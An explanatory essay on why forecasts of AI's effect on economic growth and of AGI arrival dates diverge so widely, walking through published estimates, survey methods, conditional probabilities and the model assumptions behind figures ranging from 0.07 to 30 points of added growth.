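# Why forecasts of the world in 2030 diverge so widely, and how to make them testable

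## How far apart forecasts of 2030 are, and how a forecast is stated

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy by 2030 come from academic economists, banks, official bodies, people who build or study AI systems, and experienced generalist forecasters. Most are about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and mainly about how fast it grows after inflation. The usual baseline for the United States is growth of about 2% a year, and forecasters differ widely over how much AI will add to it. The lowest published estimates imply an effect that would be hard to see in the national accounts, while the highest imply faster growth than any developed economy has sustained.

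### The spread

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen of these estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Each is given as the percentage points that AI adds to annual growth, so +1 means growth of 3% where it would otherwise have been 2%. Ten of the fourteen fall between 0.07 and 1.5 points, and nearly all of those come from economists at universities, banks and public institutions. The lowest, 0.07, is from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 0.15, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate 0.2 for Europe, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. Two estimates are a little above this range: 2.5 from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and 2.8 from a 2023 paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The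 remaining two are much higher, at 18 points from Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 from GATE, a model of AI automation built by the research organisation Epoch AI.

People who work on AI tend to forecast high growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents this scenario alongside a historical trend of 2.07% for the world economy. One speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* projected growth of 10% a year by 2035, and expected economists to call the figure insanely high and AI people to call it insanely low.

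The two camps are looser than this suggests. Korinek is an economist, and Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, as saying that he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed both groups and found almost no gap. The median forecast for American growth over 2025–2029 was 2.5% a year both among economists and among people working in AI companies and AI policy. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, so the people with the most extreme views may have stayed away. Still, the published range probably overstates how far apart ordinary members of the two groups are, since someone who expects 2.5% growth has little reason to write a paper about it. Cunningham attributes the disagreement mainly to different expectations about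 AI progress, but Karger and colleagues dispute that explanation.

Added to a 2% baseline, the smallest and largest figures in the table give growth rates of 2.1% and 32% a year. An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times as large. Over four years, roughly the time left until 2030, growth of 2.1% a year would make the economy about 9% larger than today's (1.021⁴ ≈ 1.09), and growth of 32% would make it about three times as large (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04).

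Hardly anyone forecasts exactly the second path. GATE reaches 30% growth by 2035 under its default settings, and Aschenbrenner's date is the end of the decade. Three years of 2% growth followed by one year of 32% multiply the economy by 1.40. Two people who both expect "30% growth by 2030" may therefore have in mind economies that differ in size by a factor of two, depending on when the fast growth starts. At the low end, four years of 2.1% growth leave output less than half a percent higher than four years of 2% growth. GDP in 2030 will not distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from no effect, but it will easily distinguish his estimate from GATE's.

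### Medians, intervals, probabilities and conditions

The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 stated their forecasts in every form a reader is likely to meet, so the survey is a good running example.

An economist who gives 2.5% as her median forecast thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 2.5%; she is not claiming that it will be 2.5%. For a group, the median is the middle of the members' forecasts. The survey's headline figure of 2.5% is the median of the economists' median forecasts, after a weighting that corrects for who chose to reply.

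Each economist also gave a low and a high figure for growth, the 10th and 90th percentiles, which were typically 1.0% and 4.0%. The range between the two is an 80% credible interval. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, explains this as the range in which the forecaster believes the true result will fall with 80% probability. An economist who gave the typical figures therefore saw a one in ten chance of growth below 1.0% and a one in ten chance of growth above 4.0%. Average growth of 4.5% would be unlikely under that forecast but would not refute it.

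A forecast can be stated as the probability of an event. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses them for it. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take an expert up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, respectively. Their estimates for the rapid scenario varied considerably, with a quarter of them putting it at 6.7% or less and a quarter at 20% or more.

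The 2.5% forecast is unconditional, meaning that it takes every possibility into account. A conditional forecast states what would happen if a given condition held. When asked to assume rapid progress, the economists raised their median to 3.3%, with an interval of 1.2–5.5%. A report that "economists predict 3.3% growth from AI" omits this condition, which the economists gave about a one-in-seven chance.

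The two kinds of forecast have to fit together. The economists' medians were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate and 3.3% in the rapid, and weighting them by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47,

which matches the unconditional 2.5%. Strictly, the rule holds for the expected values of one forecaster and not for the medians of a group, but as a rough check it works on most sets of forecasts. It also explains how a dull headline number can contain a dramatic belief. Had the economists expected 10% growth in the rapid scenario, with everything else unchanged, the weighted figure would have risen only to 3.4%.

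### Disagreement, doubt and different quantities

A range of forecasts can be wide because forecasters disagree, because each of them is unsure, or because they are forecasting different things. Readers often confuse these causes, though each needs a different remedy.

Two forecasts disagree in the plain sense only if they answer the same question. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, an older debate, two people estimated the probability of "explosive" growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Both took "explosive" to mean far above the past century's rate and sustained for at least a decade. One put the probability at 65%, the other at 10% to 20%.

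A forecaster's doubt is reflected in the width of her own range. In the survey, the middle half of the economists had medians between 2.0% and 3.0%, a spread of one point. The typical economist's 80% interval was three points wide. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, the middle half of them spans about 1.6 points, which is still wider than the comparable spread between economists. Karger and colleagues call the spread between forecasters' medians between-forecaster disagreement, and the spread of one forecaster's beliefs within-forecaster uncertainty.

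A group's average forecast can conceal whether its members are each unsure or disagree with each other. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) notes that forecasts of economic variables on the forecasting site Metaculus run smoothly into the future, which is compatible with people expecting dramatic effects if they are unsure when AI will improve or disagree with each other. For example, if ten forecasters each give a 90% chance to 2% growth and a 10% chance to 12%, their average expectation is 3%. The average is also 3% if nine forecasters are certain of 2% and one is certain of 12%. If growth turns out to be 2%, nobody in the first group has made a mistake, but one person in the second has made a very large one.

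The column of added growth in Cunningham's table mixes forecasts of different quantities, so its figures are not all directly comparable. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Labour productivity is output per unit of labour alone, so it also rises when workers get more equipment.

| Forecast | Points per year in the table | What the underlying figure describes |
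|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP, at most 0.71% higher in total after ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP, 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity, about 1% higher after five years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity growth, for ten years after widespread adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP almost 30% higher after ten years, on an assumed 1.5 points of productivity growth |
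| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth of output, if full automation arrives within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30 | Total growth of world output by 2035 |

Several of these figures are barely forecasts of 2030. Goldman's ten-year period begins only after businesses have widely adopted AI. The BIS economists assumed a productivity boost and calculated its effects. The last two rows are total growth rates, not additions to a baseline, so adding 2% to GATE's 30%, as the arithmetic above did, slightly overstates growth (1.30⁴ is 2.86, while 1.32⁴ is 3.04). These differences in what the figures measure are far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, but they matter a great deal among the lower forecasts, where half a percentage point separates one institution from another.

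People can make errors when they convert forecasts from one form to another. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek's 18% and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% is a ten-year total and the 18% is a yearly rate, so the ratio on a yearly basis is about 250. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports the same Acemoglu paper's estimate as 0.12 points of extra GDP growth, while Cunningham's table reports it as 0.07 points of TFP growth. Readers can also confuse levels with rates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an estimate by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be 4% higher by 2040. That sounds larger than Goldman's 1.5, but spread over fourteen years it is only about 0.3 points a year.

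Two percentages can also look comparable but measure different things. In June 2025 an expert panel estimated what share of its members would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 22.3%. Karger and colleagues asked economists for the probability that "rapid" would be the most common pick, and their answer was 14.0%. Someone certain that 22% of the panel will choose "rapid" should give it no chance of coming first, because the most popular of three options must get at least a third of the votes. Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, are hard to compare for a similar reason, since definitions of AGI vary.

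### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast is testable if people who disagree about the future can agree afterwards on what happened. Metaculus rejects the question "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous, and contrasts it with a question about the country's 2050 score in a named report on political freedom. Its rules for question writers also require exact units. They include a test, which the site credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that someone who could really see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what the writer meant.

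Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, failed that test in 2025 when he predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure the 90 percent, so people still disagreed about the result after the deadline. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection, rates the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and rules out the number of lines as a measure, but a commenter questioned whether Amodei had intended that sense.

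The survey's growth forecast is far easier to grade. It specifies a country, a measure (real GDP), a unit (average yearly change) and a period. It also includes percentiles, so a grader can give economists credit for being nearly right and for judging their own uncertainty well. The conditional version is harder to grade because the 3.3% forecast for a rapid world can't be tested if the panel chooses "moderate" at the end of 2030.

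The survey also uses "2030" to mean different periods: the average of 2025–2029 for growth, the beginning of 2030 for the share of adults in the labour force, and the end of 2030 for AI capability. A burst of AI progress in the summer of 2030 could therefore make the world count as "rapid" but come too late to affect the growth figure attached to that scenario. The average also dilutes late acceleration. If growth is 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it must average 3.9% over the remaining three years for the five-year figure to reach 3.3%.

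From early October 2026, the start of 2030 is about three years and three months away, and the end is about four years and three months away. The extra year is 24% of the longer period and 31% of the shorter one, and both shares grow as 2030 approaches. The choice between the two dates hardly matters to someone who expects 2% annual growth, since it changes the forecast size of the economy by 2%, but for someone who expects 32% growth the change is almost a third. Metaculus asks in its rules for dates written out in full, such as "January 1, 2040".

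## Checking that two forecasts describe the same event

In spring 2026, two groups that follow AI closely gave dates about twenty years apart. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

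A reader can check whether these people disagree by comparing the event, the date, the population or country, the condition attached, and the wording of the question, in that order. This order saves work because if the events differ, adjusting the dates or conditions won't make the forecasts conflict, and the effect of wording is visible only once everything else matches.

### The event

The institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. It defined AGI for them as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

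- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, the system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than forecasting its arrival directly.

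An automated coder is much narrower than AGI. It exists once a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that point, the company's AI could still be poor at tax law or procurement, so a forecaster can consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050.

Another AI Futures milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), is closer to the panel's event. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project's charts label it "AGI". Its skill threshold is higher than the 90th percentile in the institute's definition, but it has no price limit and need not be on sale. A footnote on the institute's page gives a second definition of AGI, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

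Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 23 of the 103 researchers in an online survey by the outlet Cybernews said in October 2026 that AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is too small to be strong evidence. But the definition doesn't require the system to do every occupation or to meet any price, so the same 23 people could have answered "2050" to the institute's question without contradicting themselves.

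### Date, population and condition

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and AI Futures published its dates in April, so both groups had seen roughly the same AI systems. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the AI Futures timelines to be slightly shorter. Halstead, giving his forecast for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident.

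A simplified version of the model roughly reproduces Kokotajlo's date. He estimates that AI already makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This leads to May 2028.

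The starting value is the least reliable of the three numbers. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but considers those results too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting at 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

Neither forecast concerns a particular country, whereas the growth estimates can put American and European figures in the same column. The forecasts differ in how widely the event must hold. One requires only that a single company have an automated coder, even if it never sells the system, while the institute's requires an AGI that is on the market and outperforms professionals in every sector.

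Both dates also depend on conditions that make them earlier. The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Since August, the AI Futures dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. It is less clear what the April dates assume. The forecasters acknowledge that their supporting material implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of them explicitly assumed none. Whether development will be slowed is an open question. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Dario Amodei called in September for a slower pace and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed.

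### Removing the panel's condition

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, even odds that it happens by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 without the condition is then

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

So the experts consider AGI by 2050 somewhat less likely than not. They also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming arrival before 2100. Multiplying by 0.80 turns these into 20% and 60%. The unconditional median therefore lies between 2050 (40%) and 2065 (60%), at about 2057 if we interpolate linearly. The date in "experts expect AGI in 2050" is thus about seven years too early for the question most readers have in mind.

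The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% chance and the 2050 date are separate medians and may come from different people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. Assuming it arrives, they put the chance that it does so by 2050 at 10%, 90% and 50%.

| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
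| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Cleo | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The product of the medians is 40%, but the median of the three people's own forecasts is 25%. The error disappears if the panelists who are surest of arrival also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer in every column. That pattern is more natural, so 40% is probably close, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

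### All tasks or all occupations

Forecasters can give very different dates for two questions that seem to describe the same event. The best evidence comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results up to the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

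Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", which exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

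AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. The last row here gives that round's dates, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date is the year in which the respondents' combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey taken | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
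| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The later dates for occupations than for tasks are hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, and the dates for occupations should be no later than the dates for tasks. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because the organisers assign questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

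Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for the automation of all occupations.

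In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. This contradicts the instruction to respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, since "automation of labour" sounds like something that happens in workplaces.

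Readers who see only one of the two dates get a distorted picture of what researchers think. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the earlier date, for tasks, is far more widely reported. He combined the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. His median is 26 years later than the usual headline date of 2047. Part of the difference arises because he used medians where the original analysis averaged probabilities, and he has very little confidence in that choice.

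The date when a survey collected its answers matters more than its publication date. The fourth round was published in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they reflect older opinions than the institute's survey from spring 2026. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

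### A year or a probability

The AI Impacts surveys also vary the form of the answer. Half of the respondents get a probability, such as 50%, and estimate how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. The other half get a number of years and estimate the probability that the event will happen within that time.

The form of the question affected the forecasts Adamczewski reports. For all tasks, people asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years away. People asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap was larger for all occupations, where people asked for a year put the 50% point 70 years away, while those asked for the probability within 50 years answered only 10%.

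Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away (2040, counting from 2023) when they asked for a year, and 34 years away (2057) when they asked for a probability. The published 2047 combines the two. A difference of ten or fifteen years between long-range forecasts may therefore reflect only the form of the question. It is unclear how large the effect is for events three or four years away, so the 17-year gap may not apply to forecasts of 2030.

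The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question also asks panelists to predict their colleagues' verdict. A panelist may believe that AGI will exist in 2045 and still expect the majority to take another few years to agree. An earlier question about the panel's future verdict also caused confusion. After criticism of how it had presented the answers, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

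### How much of the gap remains

Halstead has published enough detail to compare his forecast with the panel's on nearly the same event. He derives his forecast for TED-AI from his forecast for the automated coder and limits the time between them to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit, with equal probability. If the coder arrives by January 2030, which he thinks 60% likely, TED-AI follows by January 2040 in at least three of these four cases. If the coder arrives in the five years after that, which he thinks 20% likely, TED-AI follows by January 2040 in at least two of the four. Together these give

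0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.55.

His assumptions thus imply at least a 55% chance of TED-AI by the start of 2040, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. His median must fall before 2040, at least 17 years before the panel's unconditional median of about 2057. The original dates were 20 to 22 years apart. The check hardly narrowed the gap because it made both dates later. Switching from the coder to TED-AI moved the AI Futures date, and dropping the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 moved the panel's date.

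The remaining condition could still account for much of the difference. Halstead assumes development at the fastest feasible speed, while the panel's figure allows for regulation, pauses and anything else that might slow it. If a reader accepts his 55% but thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown long enough to push TED-AI past 2040, her own figure is about 28%, not far above the panel's 20%. If she thinks such a slowdown is unlikely, most of the gap remains.

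Two groups can disagree even when they answer an identical question. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With groups this small, replacing a couple of participants could have changed either median.

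Disagreement also persists in larger samples. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in forecasts among experts who answered the same questions to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. In the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski found that estimates of the probability that all occupations will be automated by 2080 or 2100 split into two clusters, near 0% and near 100%.

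The institute and AI Futures can also be compared on METR's time horizon, which leaves little room for argument about definitions. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The institute asked when a system would reach eight hours on software tasks at 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

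In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Kokotajlo thinks the horizon is doubling every four months, in which case it would reach eight hours in five and a half months. With Lifland's estimated doubling time of four and a half months, it would also reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The task length and success rate are the same for everyone, so these dates differ because the forecasters expect AI to improve at different speeds.

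## Tracing growth forecasts back to their assumptions

To forecast growth from AI, a forecaster has to assume how quickly AI will improve, how much work it can take over, how soon firms will use it, and whether it will speed up research itself. Most published growth figures come from combining a few such assumptions, so a reader who knows them can replace the ones she doubts and see how the forecast changes.

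### Acemoglu's multiplication

The lowest published estimate is also the easiest to reproduce. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings in single tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

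If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes a fifth cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 0.2% less. This approximation works best for small changes.

Cunningham lists Acemoglu's inputs. AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In each of them, AI saves 27% of the labour cost. Since tasks have other costs too, the saving on the whole task is smaller, and Acemoglu's published total implies that labour makes up about 57% of the cost. The full calculation is

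0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071,

or 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers this to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Input changed | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks: 40% instead of 20% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Labour saving: 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
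| Profitable share: 100% instead of 23% | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| All three | 9.1% | 0.9 |

The first two alternatives come from the Penn Wharton estimate, which assumes that AI could affect 40% of GDP and that the labour saving will grow to 40% over the coming decades. The 100% is only an upper limit. The profitable share has the largest effect because it has the most room to rise, and it depends on prices and reliability as much as on what AI can do in a test.

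Economists who use the same method can therefore get very different answers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. Raising each of three inputs by a factor of 2.15 would be enough to produce that difference. The IMF's economists used almost the same inputs as Acemoglu (19.9%, 23% and 27%) but a horizon of five years instead of ten, which by itself doubles the yearly figure.

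But this method cannot produce growth of 18% or 30% a year, whatever inputs are used. If AI did all human work for free, costs would fall by 57% and the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much. That is growth of about 9% a year over ten years.

Evidence from systems released in 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the assumed labour saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Someone 1.4 times as productive needs 29% less time for the same work, close to Acemoglu's 27%, and someone twice as productive needs 50% less. Such self-reports may be too high, since an experiment in 2025 found that AI made software engineers less productive. Technical workers are also probably among those AI helps most.

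The evidence on exposure is more mixed. The 20% figure comes from a 2023 study, and AI has improved a lot since then. According to the companies' own test reports, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still do badly on complex debugging. AI Frontiers points out that robots struggle to fold laundry.

Exposure is also hard to measure. An estimate for the euro area relied on GPT-4 to assess 16,937 tasks. Jones and Tonetti, who trace how past automation contributed to productivity, asked ChatGPT what fraction of each sector's tasks had been automated at different times.

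### Task difficulty as a continuum

Acemoglu expects AI to do well at "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, such as transcribing audio. He calls diagnosing a cough or teaching a class "hard" because the right action depends on context and nobody can quickly check whether it worked. Korinek objects that this treats a difference of degree as a sharp divide.

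Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a level of difficulty that rises exponentially as computing improves. Automation is complete at some date if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, as they should if the brain's computing power is finite, but never if there are always harder tasks.

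| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Gone after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year, and wages collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Gone after five years | The same, but sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear early, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year nine |

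The 18% has surprisingly little to do with AI. Once machines can do every task, labour is no longer scarce and output depends on how fast the economy accumulates machines. Korinek and Suh show that growth then approaches

(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18.

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, ρ is how much people discount the future, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming much more later. AI capability determines when the economy reaches this state, but not how fast it grows afterwards. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%.

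The same parameters imply that people save 56% of economic output. If they saved 30%, growth would be 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 5% a year, even with full automation. A reader can therefore accept full automation and still reject 18% growth. Epoch AI's GATE model also depends on very high investment. It puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, many times what companies spent.

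Korinek doesn't present 18% growth as his expectation. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), he gave business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years a probability of more than 10% each. The baseline scenario is a 20-year path from 2024 to 2044, so even someone who is sure of it need not expect 18% growth by 2030. The five-year path would fit the date, but in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) thinks robots that can do any human task will probably take more than five years, even though he assumes that capable robots follow soon after AGI.

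A fixed supply of some input would also hold growth back. When Korinek and Suh add minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, with a 10% share in production, the economy stops accumulating capital and eventually stagnates. This matters more for the long run than for 2030.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) published scenarios at the Anthropic Institute that end in 2030. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the "extreme" one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Both scenarios use the same model, so the difference comes from the assumed path of AI capability.

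Acemoglu has a good answer to the continuum argument, which is that more computing helps AI learn tasks in which it can tell success from failure, but in other tasks it can only imitate what people do on average. AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams, but these have answer keys, so the results don't show how well it does work without them. It would count against his view if AI outperformed ordinary professionals at such work, under realistic conditions and for long enough that the results become clear.

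AI Frontiers proposes a test based on wages. Acemoglu's view gains support if copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses and teachers holds steady. Korinek's does if pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain. For 2030, the test is weaker than it looks because wages rise slightly in the first years of Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, so steady pay for nurses would fit both views.

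### How soon firms use what AI can do

AI Frontiers attributes the gap between the forecasts from Goldman Sachs (1.5 percentage points a year) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, about 0.5) to disagreement about how easily the economy can absorb AI. Part of the gap is a difference in units, because Goldman's figure is for labour productivity and the OECD's is for total factor productivity (TFP). In 2024 OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 points a year to American TFP, or 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity. In 2025 they raised the labour productivity range to 0.4–1.3 points for countries with high exposure to AI, such as the United States and Britain, with gains up to 50% smaller in several other G7 economies. The top of that range is only 0.2 points below Goldman's estimate.

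The OECD's economists combine a 30% cost saving per task with each sector's exposure to AI and an assumed rate of adoption. Goldman's analysts sorted the activities of more than 900 occupations by difficulty and concluded that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. That is more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%, so Goldman and Acemoglu differ mainly over how many tasks AI could take over. Goldman is cautious about timing. Its analysts note that past productivity booms started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. If the breakthrough was the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Goldman's ten years of faster growth would begin around 2042.

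AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took 40 years to integrate into the economy and computers took 20. To see how much such lags matter for 2030, suppose that AI will raise productivity by 15% once every firm uses it fully, roughly Goldman's figure, and that the gain arrives evenly.

| Time until full use | Gain in four years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years, like electricity | 1.5% | 0.4 |
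| 20 years, like computers | 3% | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 6% | 1.5 |

Two people who agree completely about what AI can do can still make forecasts of growth to 2030 that differ by a factor of four. The gap would be even larger early in adoption, which tends to start slowly and then speed up.

According to AI Frontiers, AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but legal and insurance requirements delay its use. A hospital needs a system that the device regulator has approved, an insurer that pays for its readings, and clarity about who is liable for a missed tumour. State licensing boards also have a say. The IMF's economists calculated that regulation could reduce Europe's gains from AI by more than 30% if it halves AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors it covers.

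Those who expect faster adoption reply that AI, unlike electricity, can speed its own adoption by helping with compliance paperwork and connecting old software, and that firms that make money from it will press for changes in the rules. This is plausible for work inside a firm but less convincing for liability law or licensing boards, where the delay comes from people who have to agree. If institutions matter less than the sceptics think, AI use in health care and other licensed sectors should start to grow as fast as it does in software and finance. If the sceptics are right, AI use in licensed sectors should level off even as AI's test results keep improving.

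Adoption so far looks modest. In May 2026, AI Frontiers cited US Census Bureau data showing AI use below 10% in most sectors. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The number of firms that use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. In the euro area, about 75% of large firms use AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees use it regularly.

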